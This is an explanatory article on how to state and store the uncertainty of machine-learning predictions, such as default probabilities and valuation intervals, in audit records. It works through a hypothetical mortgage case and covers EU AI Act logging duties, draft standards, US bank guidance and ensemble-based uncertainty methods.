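# Reporting the uncertainty of machine-learning predictions in audit records

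## What an audit record is for and what a stated uncertainty means

An audit record of an AI-assisted decision is a time-stamped entry about one case. It records what the system predicted, which version of the model made the prediction, and what people then did, so that somebody else can later reconstruct and judge the decision. Many of these decisions now start from the output of a machine-learning model, a program that has learned a rule from past cases, and that output is nearly always uncertain. An entry that contains only "predicted: no default" looks the same whether the estimated risk was 1% or 49%. Adding a statement of uncertainty (a probability, a range of values or a list of possible outcomes) removes that ambiguity, provided that readers know what the statement means. Often they don't, because the usual word, "confidence", is used for several different quantities.

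Work on audit trails has mostly concerned gaps other than unreported uncertainty. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines a trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who approved them. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompts and settings were active and who had authorised them. Investigators could not tell from this information how far anyone should have trusted the advice when the customer received it.

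### One application, from input to record

A hypothetical mortgage lender runs two models on every application. One estimates the probability of default, which the lender defines as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years. The other estimates the property's sale price. A self-employed woman asks to borrow $300,000. She enters her income and debts on a form, and the lender's software adds her credit history and the location, size and age of the house. The default model returns 14%. The valuation model returns $380,000, with a 90% prediction interval of $340,000 to $425,000. A 90% prediction interval should contain the true sale price in 90% of cases.

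A loan officer makes the decision. Company policy caps loans at 85% of the property's value and allows a default probability of up to about 17%. The predicted 14% is within the limit. The loan is 79% of the estimated value, which also passes, but 88% of the value at the low end of the interval, which exceeds the cap. The officer therefore orders a survey. The surveyor values the house at $365,000, which makes the loan 82% of the value, and the officer approves it. The software stores the inputs, the model versions, both outputs with their uncertainty, the survey, the decision and the officer's reason. Without the interval, a later reader could not tell why a loan at 79% of the estimated value needed a survey.

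Different people will open that entry. Cobbe, Lee and Singh, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), expect investigations by compliance teams inside the organisation and by regulators, civil society groups and individuals outside it, with disclosure sometimes following from a data-access request, a regulator's order or a court case. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), they leave the format of the records to future guidance. What the format has to deliver depends on the reader's question:

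- The operator, meaning the staff who run the system, wants to know whether the models still behave as they did at release, and which cases a person should look at.
- An internal auditor asks whether the officer followed policy, given the figures on his screen that day.
- A regulator looks across thousands of entries and asks whether the stated probabilities match what happened, for all kinds of applicants (legal duties to keep logs exist partly for this purpose).
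- The applicant asks why the lender treated her as it did, and whether another reasonable assessment would have come out differently.
- A court asks what the lender knew at the time and whether acting on it was reasonable.

These readers don't have the same access to the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that internal teams can typically inspect the model, regulators can see part or all of it, and users can see only its inputs and outputs. The applicant and her lawyer cannot rerun the valuation model to find out how wide its interval was, so they will know only if the entry includes it. The court has a further handicap, since it will usually read the entry already knowing that something went wrong.

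### The terms

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the applications that receive 14%, about 14% should end in default. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes the condition as

$$P(Y=1 \mid s(X)=r)=r \quad \text{for every } r,$$

where $s(X)$ is the score that applicant $X$ receives and $Y=1$ means that the predicted outcome occurs. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, starts from something more general. Predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if the probabilities add up to the number of events. If the probabilities for 500 applications add up to 50, then 50 defaults should follow, and calibration is silent on which 50.

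Coverage is the corresponding measure for ranges. It is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. If a model gives 90% intervals for the prices of 1,000 houses that later sell, about 900 of the sale prices should fall inside their intervals.

Methods that guarantee coverage assume exchangeability, meaning that the order in which cases arrive carries no information, so new cases resemble old ones. Exchangeability is a judgement based on what is known at the time, and Dawid (2014) shows in *On Individual Risk* how easily new knowledge upsets it. An examiner who knows nothing about a group of students can reasonably take the group's failure rate as each student's risk. Once she learns that one of them, Karl, is particularly bright, that rate is still correct for the group but no longer suitable for him.

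Distribution shift occurs when the cases a model meets begin to differ from those used to train and calibrate it. For the lender, a jump in interest rates would cause this. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, warn that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay so on meaningfully different data, and that such shifts are hard to detect. A stored 14% therefore always depends on the unwritten assumption that cases at the time resembled those used for training and calibration.

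Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification models, gives the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true probability of each outcome given the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, and it should shrink as data accumulate. Given only the lender's form, uncertainty about whether the applicant will fall ill next year is aleatoric. If the lender has seen few self-employed borrowers, its uncertainty about their default rate is epistemic. The division depends on the inputs, so adding one, such as the applicant's bank statements, can remove uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric.

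The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has other problems too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither aleatoric nor removable by any amount of further data of the kind the system already collects, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. As a rough parallel, suppose a lender always refuses a certain type of applicant. Ten more years under the same policy will not show whether such applicants would have repaid, but a small trial of lending to them would begin to. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) documents that researchers have used "epistemic" for mathematically different quantities, based on densities, information and variances. An entry that reads "epistemic uncertainty: 0.03" is therefore nearly useless unless the formula is also on file.

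### Four numbers that people call confidence

Suppose a note in the applicant's file reads "confidence: 90%". It could refer to any of the following.

| Number | In the mortgage case | What it describes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model score | 0.31, the default model's output before any adjustment | The strength of the model's response to this input | Risky applicants scoring below safe ones; as a frequency it promises nothing |
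| Calibrated probability | 14% | The default rate among applicants who receive this figure | Many such loans with a clearly different default rate |
| Coverage level | 90%, for the valuation interval | The share of sale prices that fall inside their intervals | Many sales, with far fewer than 90% inside |
| Overall accuracy | 90% of past applications classified correctly | The model's record on a whole set of test cases | A recount on cases with known outcomes |

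Raw scores cause the most trouble because they often look like probabilities. Rudner and Toner give two reasons to distrust them. First, training rewards a model for accurate outputs rather than calibrated ones, so a prediction scored 99.9% is not necessarily more likely to be right than one scored 95%. Second, a classifier's scores must add up to one across the available outcomes. A classifier that reads handwritten postcodes must distribute its scores over the ten digits even when it receives a picture of an insect, because it has no "none of the above" option. In the mortgage case, a separate calibration step that the lender fitted on past loans turned the raw 0.31 into 14%. Recording 0.31 as the "probability of default" would more than double the stated risk and put the applicant above the 17% limit.

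Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction. If 10% of applicants default, a program that labels every applicant "will repay" is right 90% of the time. That figure summarizes all the program's past predictions and provides no information about the woman in front of the loan officer, whose estimated chance of repaying is 86%.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 4,000 people apply for a loan and 400 of them would default if they got it. A flat model gives everyone a 10% chance of default. A split model gives 3,000 applicants a 5% chance and the other 1,000 a 25% chance, and 150 people in the larger group and 250 in the smaller one would default. Both models are perfectly calibrated. They also have the same accuracy, because neither gives anyone a chance of default above 50%, so both classify all 4,000 as likely to repay.

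Now let a repaid loan earn the lender $10,000 and a default cost it $50,000. Lending at default probability $p$ pays if

$$(1-p)\cdot 10{,}000 > p\cdot 50{,}000, \quad \text{that is, if } p < 1/6,$$

which is where the policy limit of about 17% comes from. With the flat model everyone is below the limit. The lender makes 4,000 loans and earns 3,600 × $10,000 − 400 × $50,000 = $16 million. With the split model it lends only to the 3,000 and earns 2,850 × $10,000 − 150 × $50,000 = $21 million. (Of the 1,000 people it turns away, 750 would have repaid. The split model is better for the lender; those 750 may see it differently.)

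Höltgen does a similar calculation for carrying an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of three units and carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a loss of one, so it is better to take it whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 25%. He proves that if forecasts are calibrated at each stated value, the total payoff of any such threshold rule can be calculated in advance from the forecasts alone. Both totals above, $16 million and $21 million, follow from the models' probabilities before any borrower has missed a payment. This is his reply to Perdomo and Recht, who hold that calibration is valuable for communication and doesn't mean much beyond a shared interpretation. Even that would justify calibrating the forecasts in a stored record, since the number is there mostly so that the lender and a stranger reading the file years later interpret it the same way. But a regulator who tested only calibration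 would pass the flat model.

The missing property is sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) define in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* as the concentration of the predictions. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. The paper recommends maximising sharpness subject to calibration. The condition matters because a model that gives every applicant either 0% or 100% is as sharp as possible, but dangerous if it is often wrong.

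Like probabilities, ranges can have the stated coverage and still be of little use. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who knows the current state of the weather, with a "climatological" one, who issues the same long-run distribution every day. Both pass the standard check, a histogram of where the outcomes fell within the forecast distributions, which should be roughly flat. But the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are about 41% wider, because the variance is twice as large. A third forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students, each biased in a different way. Every forecast is off, but the errors nearly cancel, so the histogram is still almost flat. Like the climatological forecaster, a valuation model that gave every house the same city-wide price range could reach 90% coverage and still be no help to a loan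 officer.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured a link between sharpness and ideal forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) supports part of this conjecture by showing that, among forecasts whose outcomes follow the stated distribution, a forecast has the smallest average loss exactly when it is the sharpest.

### What 14% can mean for one applicant

The applicant will either default or not, and only once, so it is not obvious where a figure of 14% comes from. Suppose that 18% of the lender's past self-employed borrowers defaulted, and 7% of its past borrowers with a spotless ten-year credit history. She belongs to both groups. Only 22 past borrowers belonged to both, and two of them (9%) defaulted. Four of the 22 also bought in her town, and none of those four defaulted. The more closely a group resembles her, the fewer people it contains, until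 she is alone in it. This is the reference-class problem: her probability of default depends on how one classifies her, and the data do not determine which classification to use. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that versions of the problem affect both people who equate probability with frequency and those who hold rival interpretations, including the one that reads probabilities as degrees of belief.

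A machine-learning model has the same problem, because it classifies each case by a formula that uses whichever inputs its builders chose. Höltgen concludes that every probability is the output of a prediction method, meaning a choice of which features of the case to consider and a rule for turning them into a number. The stored 14% therefore applies to the applicant as described by these inputs to this version of the model. Different inputs may produce a different figure that is just as defensible.

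Checking calibration separately for each group does not repair this, although people often claim that it gives a score the same meaning for everyone. When the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, of racial disparities in its false positives, the developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups. Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups at once, and that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in all of them. She proves this by grouping together exactly the people an imperfect model gets wrong. For example, among the applicants who received 14% and went on to default, the default rate is 100%. That group is contrived, but nobody has shown that the groups an auditor happens to check are the ones that matter for a particular applicant.

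Suppose the borrower defaults after eighteen months, and her file records a 14% probability of default. Her default doesn't show whether the model was wrong. If the figure was right, 14 of every 100 such borrowers default, and she may be one of them. If the right figure was 28%, her default was twice as likely, so it favours 28% over 14% by two to one, which is weak evidence. A single outcome can refute a stated probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%.

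More outcomes help only up to a point. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, which the members' outcomes cannot fully determine. When 14 of 100 borrowers default, all 100 may have had a 14% risk, or 14 may have been certain to default and the other 86 certain to pay. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose half the days at random beforehand and made rain certain on those. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from their records.

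A lender can test the figure's performance over many cases. Dawid recommends judging forecasts against outcomes, without reference to "true probabilities". Of 500 loans with a stated default probability of 14%, about 70 should default, give or take about 8 if the defaults are independent. A count of 110 would discredit the figure. The margin has to be wider in a recession, when defaults cluster.

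The same logic gives an applicant something to contest. Suppose a rival model, equally accurate overall, gives her a 22% risk of default, above the lender's limit. Roth and colleagues show that if two models differ substantially on a large share of people, at least one can be improved. The method collects cases where the same model predicts the higher risk. The models then predict different average default rates for a large group, and past loans show the actual rate, so at least one model must be wrong and can be corrected. Each correction reduces that model's squared error, so the procedure soon ends with two models that agree on nearly everyone. Both sides must accept the same data, however, and a rejected applicant rarely has access to the lender's data.

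It also leaves perhaps 1% of people on whom the models still differ. Because these cases are few, Roth and colleagues suggest sending them to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours the person. At this lender, that would mean sending an application to a loan officer whenever the two models' predictions fall on opposite sides of 17%.

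## What laws and standards ask a record to say about uncertainty

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the current guidance for American banks requires a stored prediction to include an estimate of its uncertainty. The AI Act requires logs, and it separately requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy and help users interpret the outputs. The legal case for recording uncertainty is an inference from these duties, since compliance with them is harder to prove without that record. Official guides and technical standards add recommendations, but most of these documents are voluntary and several are unfinished.

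### What the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) concern systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the mortgage lender operated in the EU, it would be the deployer of its default model, and also the provider if it had built the model itself. The valuation model's status is less clear. Pricing houses is not on the list, but a regulator might treat the model as part of the same credit-assessment system.

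Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the records must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article 12 does not mention uncertainty estimates, and for most systems it doesn't name any fields, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

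The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Article 12 requires logs for these systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not require the similarity score, which face-matching systems typically compute and compare with a threshold to decide whether to report a match. A reviewer with only the required fields may therefore be unable to tell a near-certain match from one that barely passed the threshold.

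Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial-services law keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, quotes both articles in a guide to record-keeping.

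The AI Act's six-month minimum is too short to test a default probability. The lender counts defaults over two years, so if it deleted an entry after six months, the prediction would be gone eighteen months before anyone could compare it with the full outcome. A regulator could cite the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" as grounds for expecting longer retention, and financial-services law may require it anyway.

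None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for systems listed in Annex III, but the EU has since postponed it through an amending regulation. Parliament took its position on that regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which are AI in products with their own EU safety rules.

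### The argument from Articles 13 to 15

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must give the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also help deployers interpret the output, where applicable, and explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

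In the mortgage case, the loan officer can interpret "14%" only if he knows it is a calibrated probability, and the instructions are the obvious place to tell him. If someone later asks whether he oversaw the system or just accepted its figures, the stored interval and the survey order are evidence that he had grounds for doubt and acted on them.

Stored intervals also make a declared level of accuracy testable. If the provider declares 90% coverage for its valuation intervals, anyone checking that figure on real applications needs the intervals the model issued or a way to reproduce them exactly. Article 72, which AESIA also quotes, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate its continuing compliance.

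The argument has several weak points. Articles 13 and 15 require information about the system as a whole, in a manual. A provider could declare that its valuations are off by 6% on average without computing an interval for any house, and checking that claim would take only the predictions and the sale prices. Article 14 covers what overseers can notice and do when they make a decision, so showing them an interval might be enough even if nobody stored it. Experiments would be needed to find out whether seeing the interval makes overseers less prone to automation bias.

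*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), also interprets Article 12 narrowly. It defines traceability under that article as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log showing that the right version of the valuation model had processed an ordinary mortgage application might satisfy this definition without showing how uncertain the valuation was. The definition also does not cover verification by the applicant or the court.

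A lender's internal auditor can recompute the interval from the inputs and model version on file if the old version still runs and gives the same output each time, so another objection is that the record need not include the interval. But an outsider without access cannot recompute it, and neither can a lender whose supplier has withdrawn the model.

So a lender could probably comply with Article 12 without storing any uncertainty estimates. The inference is most convincing where the provider has declared a calibration or coverage figure, or where a human check depends on the estimate, as the mortgage lender's survey does. (The consequences of a missing record in a liability case are a separate matter.)

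### The Spanish guide

AESIA's guide, dated 10 December 2025, is closer to an official recommendation. It developed from Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, in which companies work with officials and advisers to try out compliance with the Act. It is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as the law and standards change.

One of AESIA's three running examples is an employer that uses face recognition to record attendance. The suggested entry includes the image, the person identified, whether the system found a match, any errors and the "confidence level of the identification". AESIA does not explain what that level measures. It might be a raw similarity score or a calibrated probability that the match is correct.

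The other two examples have no such field. For a system that evaluates employees for promotion, AESIA suggests storing the candidates' profiles, their scores, the assessors' comments and the reasons for each decision. For a system that delivers insulin, it suggests storing the time, type and amount of each dose, the blood glucose before and after, and any alerts. There is no obvious reason why confidence should matter more for clocking in than for insulin, so the difference may only reflect that face-recognition software usually produces a confidence figure. AESIA presents all three examples as illustrations, so the omission is not advice against recording uncertainty.

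The guide's general list of common fields could include uncertainty. It lists the system's outputs and "any additional information generated by the system", which would cover a prediction interval if the system computes one. It also lists metrics for the quality of results and gives accuracy as the example, but accuracy describes a set of cases rather than the individual case in the file.

AESIA's method for choosing fields gives a more direct reason to record the interval. AESIA tells organisations to review the measures they have adopted against each risk and decide which need evidence. The lender's survey is one such measure, and the lender needs the interval to show that the survey worked on a particular application.

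### The standards

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites one, providers that comply with it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. If such a standard required an uncertainty field, many providers would include one even though Article 12 does not mention one.

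EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, covers a provider's quality management system, meaning the organisation's procedures. CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Two other standards deal with logs directly. ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical foundation, and prEN 18229-1 relates it to the European legal requirements (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

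The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a log entry as metadata, such as a timestamp and a source, plus content, such as input features or output values. An interval would fit among the output values, though the draft does not give it as an example. The draft also lists events that should trigger logging, including outlier inputs, inputs from outside the system's domain and model drift (a gradual change in the model's behaviour or performance). These entries would help a later reader decide how far to trust a stated uncertainty. For example, if someone applies for a loan on a converted windmill, a valuation model trained on ordinary houses may still return a price with a 90% interval. An "out-of-domain input" entry would give the reader reason to doubt the 90%.

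A separate clause covers the information that a log must or should contain. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists error details, the steps taken to handle errors, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It mentions no confidence or uncertainty field. The list suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about software faults, but a short summary of a draft is only weak evidence about the final text.

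The draft also requires providers to document the log's data structures and to justify their criteria for logging events. A provider would then have to describe a field called "uncertainty", though perhaps only as a decimal number, without its formula. The introduction also gives reasons to limit logging, which costs money and can slow a system down.

prEN 18229-1 comes nearest to the subject when it gives "changes in accuracy of AI predictions" as an example of an event. Such an entry might record that the average valuation error rose from 6% to 9% over a quarter. That would tell an auditor to be more careful with valuations from those months, but it would not replace the interval for a particular house. On retention the draft goes further than the Act's six months. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN would require providers to keep logs until the harm can be identified and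 attributed.

Standards on uncertainty itself have developed separately. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as DIN SPEC 92005, is a German specification on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. Its requirements and recommendations cover statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, and whether people can understand the uncertainty results and the method behind them. An annex covers calibration metrics, methods for correcting poor calibration, and reliability diagrams, which plot stated probabilities against observed frequencies. The worked examples are a landing drone and traffic sign recognition. No clause heading mentions logs, so a lender could use the specification to improve its intervals but would have to decide for itself how to store them.

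An international counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 25223, is in preparation. The proposal, IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, has almost the same layout as the German document. It argues that training data often cannot represent every situation a system will encounter, and that good uncertainty estimates would help people monitor the system in use. It also lists nine related standards, published or in development, and notes that none covers uncertainty quantification in detail.

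| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Providers' quality management | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, international | Final draft in June 2026, according to Smith |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Enquiry from 28 May to 27 July 2026; not final |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Uncertainty in machine learning | Published March 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Uncertainty in AI systems | In development; registered August 2024 |

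Two of these entries may be out of date. ISO/IEC 24970 may have progressed since June. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) already uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but pairs it with a European version still in final draft. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also still lists the international text as a final draft. The registration date for TS 25223 comes from a Serbian catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024), and that entry may lag behind the committee's work.

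The enquiry dates for prEN 18229-1 come from the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026). CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. If it does, providers of credit-scoring systems will have the final text about six months before Article 12 applies to them.

### The United States

American rules on this subject differ by sector. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It covers managing such software over its lifetime and the documents that manufacturers submit to market it. FDA guidance of this type makes recommendations that do not bind manufacturers, even once it is final.

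For banks, the main document is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which three federal banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for failing to follow it, though the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and other AI models, but excludes generative AI (which produces content such as text) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence). It would cover a model that predicts defaults but not a chatbot that discusses mortgages with customers, although the agencies still expect banks to put suitable controls on such tools.

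SR 26-2 does not call for an uncertainty estimate in each record. Its closest recommendation is outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the results deviate persistently from the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring serves a similar purpose when products, clients or market conditions change. Both are much more informative if the bank has stored the predicted probabilities. If its records said only "within the limit", the bank could count the defaults among approved loans, but it could not tell whether borrowers with a predicted default probability of 14% defaulted more often than those with 3%.

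The guidance applies the same principles to models that banks buy from vendors. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method. The bank may then be unable to recreate an old prediction, so the stored output could be its only evidence for an outcomes analysis.

In 2024, six federal agencies adopted a binding rule that sets quality-control standards for automated valuation models. It took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies to mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities when they use such models to value a borrower's main home. They must have policies and controls designed to ensure "a high level of confidence in the estimates", protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest and comply with anti-discrimination law. The controls must also include testing on random samples.

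A lender could comply with this rule by testing the average error of its valuations, because the rule does not use "confidence" as a statistical term, set a coverage level or require a prediction interval. If the lender also stored an interval with each valuation, the random-sample test could check whether the intervals were the right width. In a sample of 200 past valuations of houses that had since sold, about 180 of the sale prices should lie inside their 90% intervals. A count of 150 would show that the intervals were too narrow, even if the valuations were right on average.

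## Estimating a probability and its spread with ensembles

These laws and standards mostly let the lender choose how to compute uncertainty. For a default probability, a common method is to train the same model several times and use the average of the results as the prediction. The spread of the results shows how much the prediction depends on random variation in training.

### How a classifier produces a probability

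Suppose the lender's default model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value to the next layer. The first layer takes in the applicant's income, debts and credit history. The last layer produces a single score $z$, which can be any positive or negative number, and a formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

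$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For the self-employed applicant the score is −0.8. That gives 0.31, the raw output that the lender's calibration step turns into 14%. (With more than two possible outcomes, a similar formula called the softmax makes the outputs add up to one.)

The weights come from training. The software starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with what past borrowers did, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these last two steps many thousands of times and ends with one set of weights, which gives one number per application.

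The formula turns any score into a probability, whether the training data contained ten thousand similar borrowers or none. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, describe a network that assigns a point far from its training data to one class with probability 1. The lender's model could be similarly overconfident. Suppose that past borrowers earned at most $300,000, that the score at that income is −2 (a 12% default risk), and that it falls by 0.5 for every further $100,000. Someone earning $2 million then gets a score of −10.5, or a default risk of 0.003%, although the lender has no data on such borrowers. The calibration step can't correct this estimate, because it was fitted on the same kind of past loans.

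A model's prediction for an applicant is uncertain if other weights that fit the past loans equally well would give her a different probability. Detecting this uncertainty requires more than one set of weights.

### Training five networks

The obvious remedy is to train more networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this old idea into a recipe for estimating uncertainty:

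1. Choose one network design and give every member of the ensemble all the training data.
2. Start each member from different random weights, and feed it the data in a different random order.
3. Train the members separately, with an error measure that a network minimises by giving the correct probabilities.
4. Run each new case through all the members and average their probabilities.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" recommends five members by default. The members share a design and a dataset but end up with different weights, because a large network can fit the same data in many ways and its random starting weights affect which one it reaches. Their predictions tend to agree where past cases are plentiful and to differ more where cases are scarce, because the data constrain them less there.

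The method also works for house prices, except that each member returns a price and an estimate of its likely error. Suppose five members value the applicant's house at $370,000, $375,000, $380,000, $385,000 and $390,000, each with a standard deviation of $25,000. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their five prices, which gives a standard deviation of about $26,000. The five prices alone have a standard deviation of only $7,000, so a record that reported this figure would understate the valuation's uncertainty by a factor of nearly four.

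Early tests favoured ensembles. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several methods on images, text and online advertising as they made the test data less like the training data. Every method got worse as this shift grew, but ensembles did best on most measures, and five members were enough to get most of the benefit. The advertising test is the closest to mortgage lending because it used tables of numbers and categories. The researchers replaced some entries at random to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Ensembles were ahead at most levels of shift, though dropout, which needs less computation, overtook them on one measure once more than 60% of the entries were random. A simple recalibration fitted on the original data left the probabilities worse than no recalibration.

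Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still treats deep ensembles as the standard against which to measure other methods. It adds that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated, and that *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found much of the benefit available with less computation. Ovadia and colleagues had tried one alternative that needs less computation, doubling the width of a single image network, and found no improvement under medium or large shifts. A lender should therefore compare an ensemble with one well-calibrated model on its own loans before committing to five models. It may also have to recalibrate the ensemble's average, because averaging does not guarantee calibration.

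### Cheaper substitutes

Dropout was originally a training technique. At each step the software switches off a random selection of units so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. The same application then passes through the network many times, each time with different units switched off, and the outputs form a distribution. In one experiment they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for a prediction far outside the measured period. The predicted value was absurd whether or not dropout was left on, but only leaving it on gave a warning, in the form of a wide spread.

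Dropout needs only one training run, but each prediction can take much more computation. In the advertising test, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes per prediction, about 25 times as many as a five-member ensemble needs. Dropout also makes records harder to reproduce because the spread depends on random draws. An auditor who reruns the application will get a slightly different figure unless the lender stored the draws or the seed that generated them.

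The bootstrap varies the training data. Each member trains on a sample of the past loans, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set, so some loans appear several times and others not at all. This works well for simple models such as logistic regression, which reach the same weights from any random start. For large networks it can reduce accuracy, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) confirmed this cause by training image classifiers on 63% of the data without duplicates, which reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The bootstrap saves money only if the models are cheap to train.

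The Laplace approximation starts from one finished network and examines how sharply the training error rises when a weight changes. If it rises steeply, the data determine that weight closely. If it hardly rises, many other values would have done nearly as well. The method represents the weights by a bell-shaped distribution, with covariance

$$\Sigma=\left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)\big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}\right)^{-1},$$

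where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error, including any penalty on large weights, and $\hat\theta$ the trained weights. Steep directions receive a narrow distribution and flat ones a wide distribution, and the spread in the weights produces a spread in the predictions. For a network with a million weights the full matrix would have a trillion entries, so practitioners simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer.

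*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Laplace approximation competes with more popular methods while using much less computation. Gillis and Trappenberg, however, rate the last-layer version near or below using the network's highest output for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They rate deep ensembles highest, with dropout in the middle. Their ratings combine studies with different data and designs, so they are only a rough guide.

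| Method | Training | Cost per prediction | What the spread leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, five members | Five full runs | Five passes | Errors that all the members share |
| Bootstrap, five members | Five runs on resampled data | Five passes | Faults in the common data or design |
| Dropout | One run | One pass per draw, sometimes over 100 | Very different solutions that fit equally well |
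| Last-layer Laplace | One run and a curvature calculation | About one pass | Uncertainty in the earlier layers, and very different solutions |

Some ensembles designed to save compute have members that barely differ. BatchEnsemble gives each member small adjustments to a common set of weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that its members behave almost like a single model. Repeated answers from one language model also come from a single set of weights. An auditor who finds low disagreement in a file should therefore check which method produced it. For a small default model, five passes take almost no compute, so the lender has little reason to choose a method that saves it.

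### Two applicants with a 14% risk

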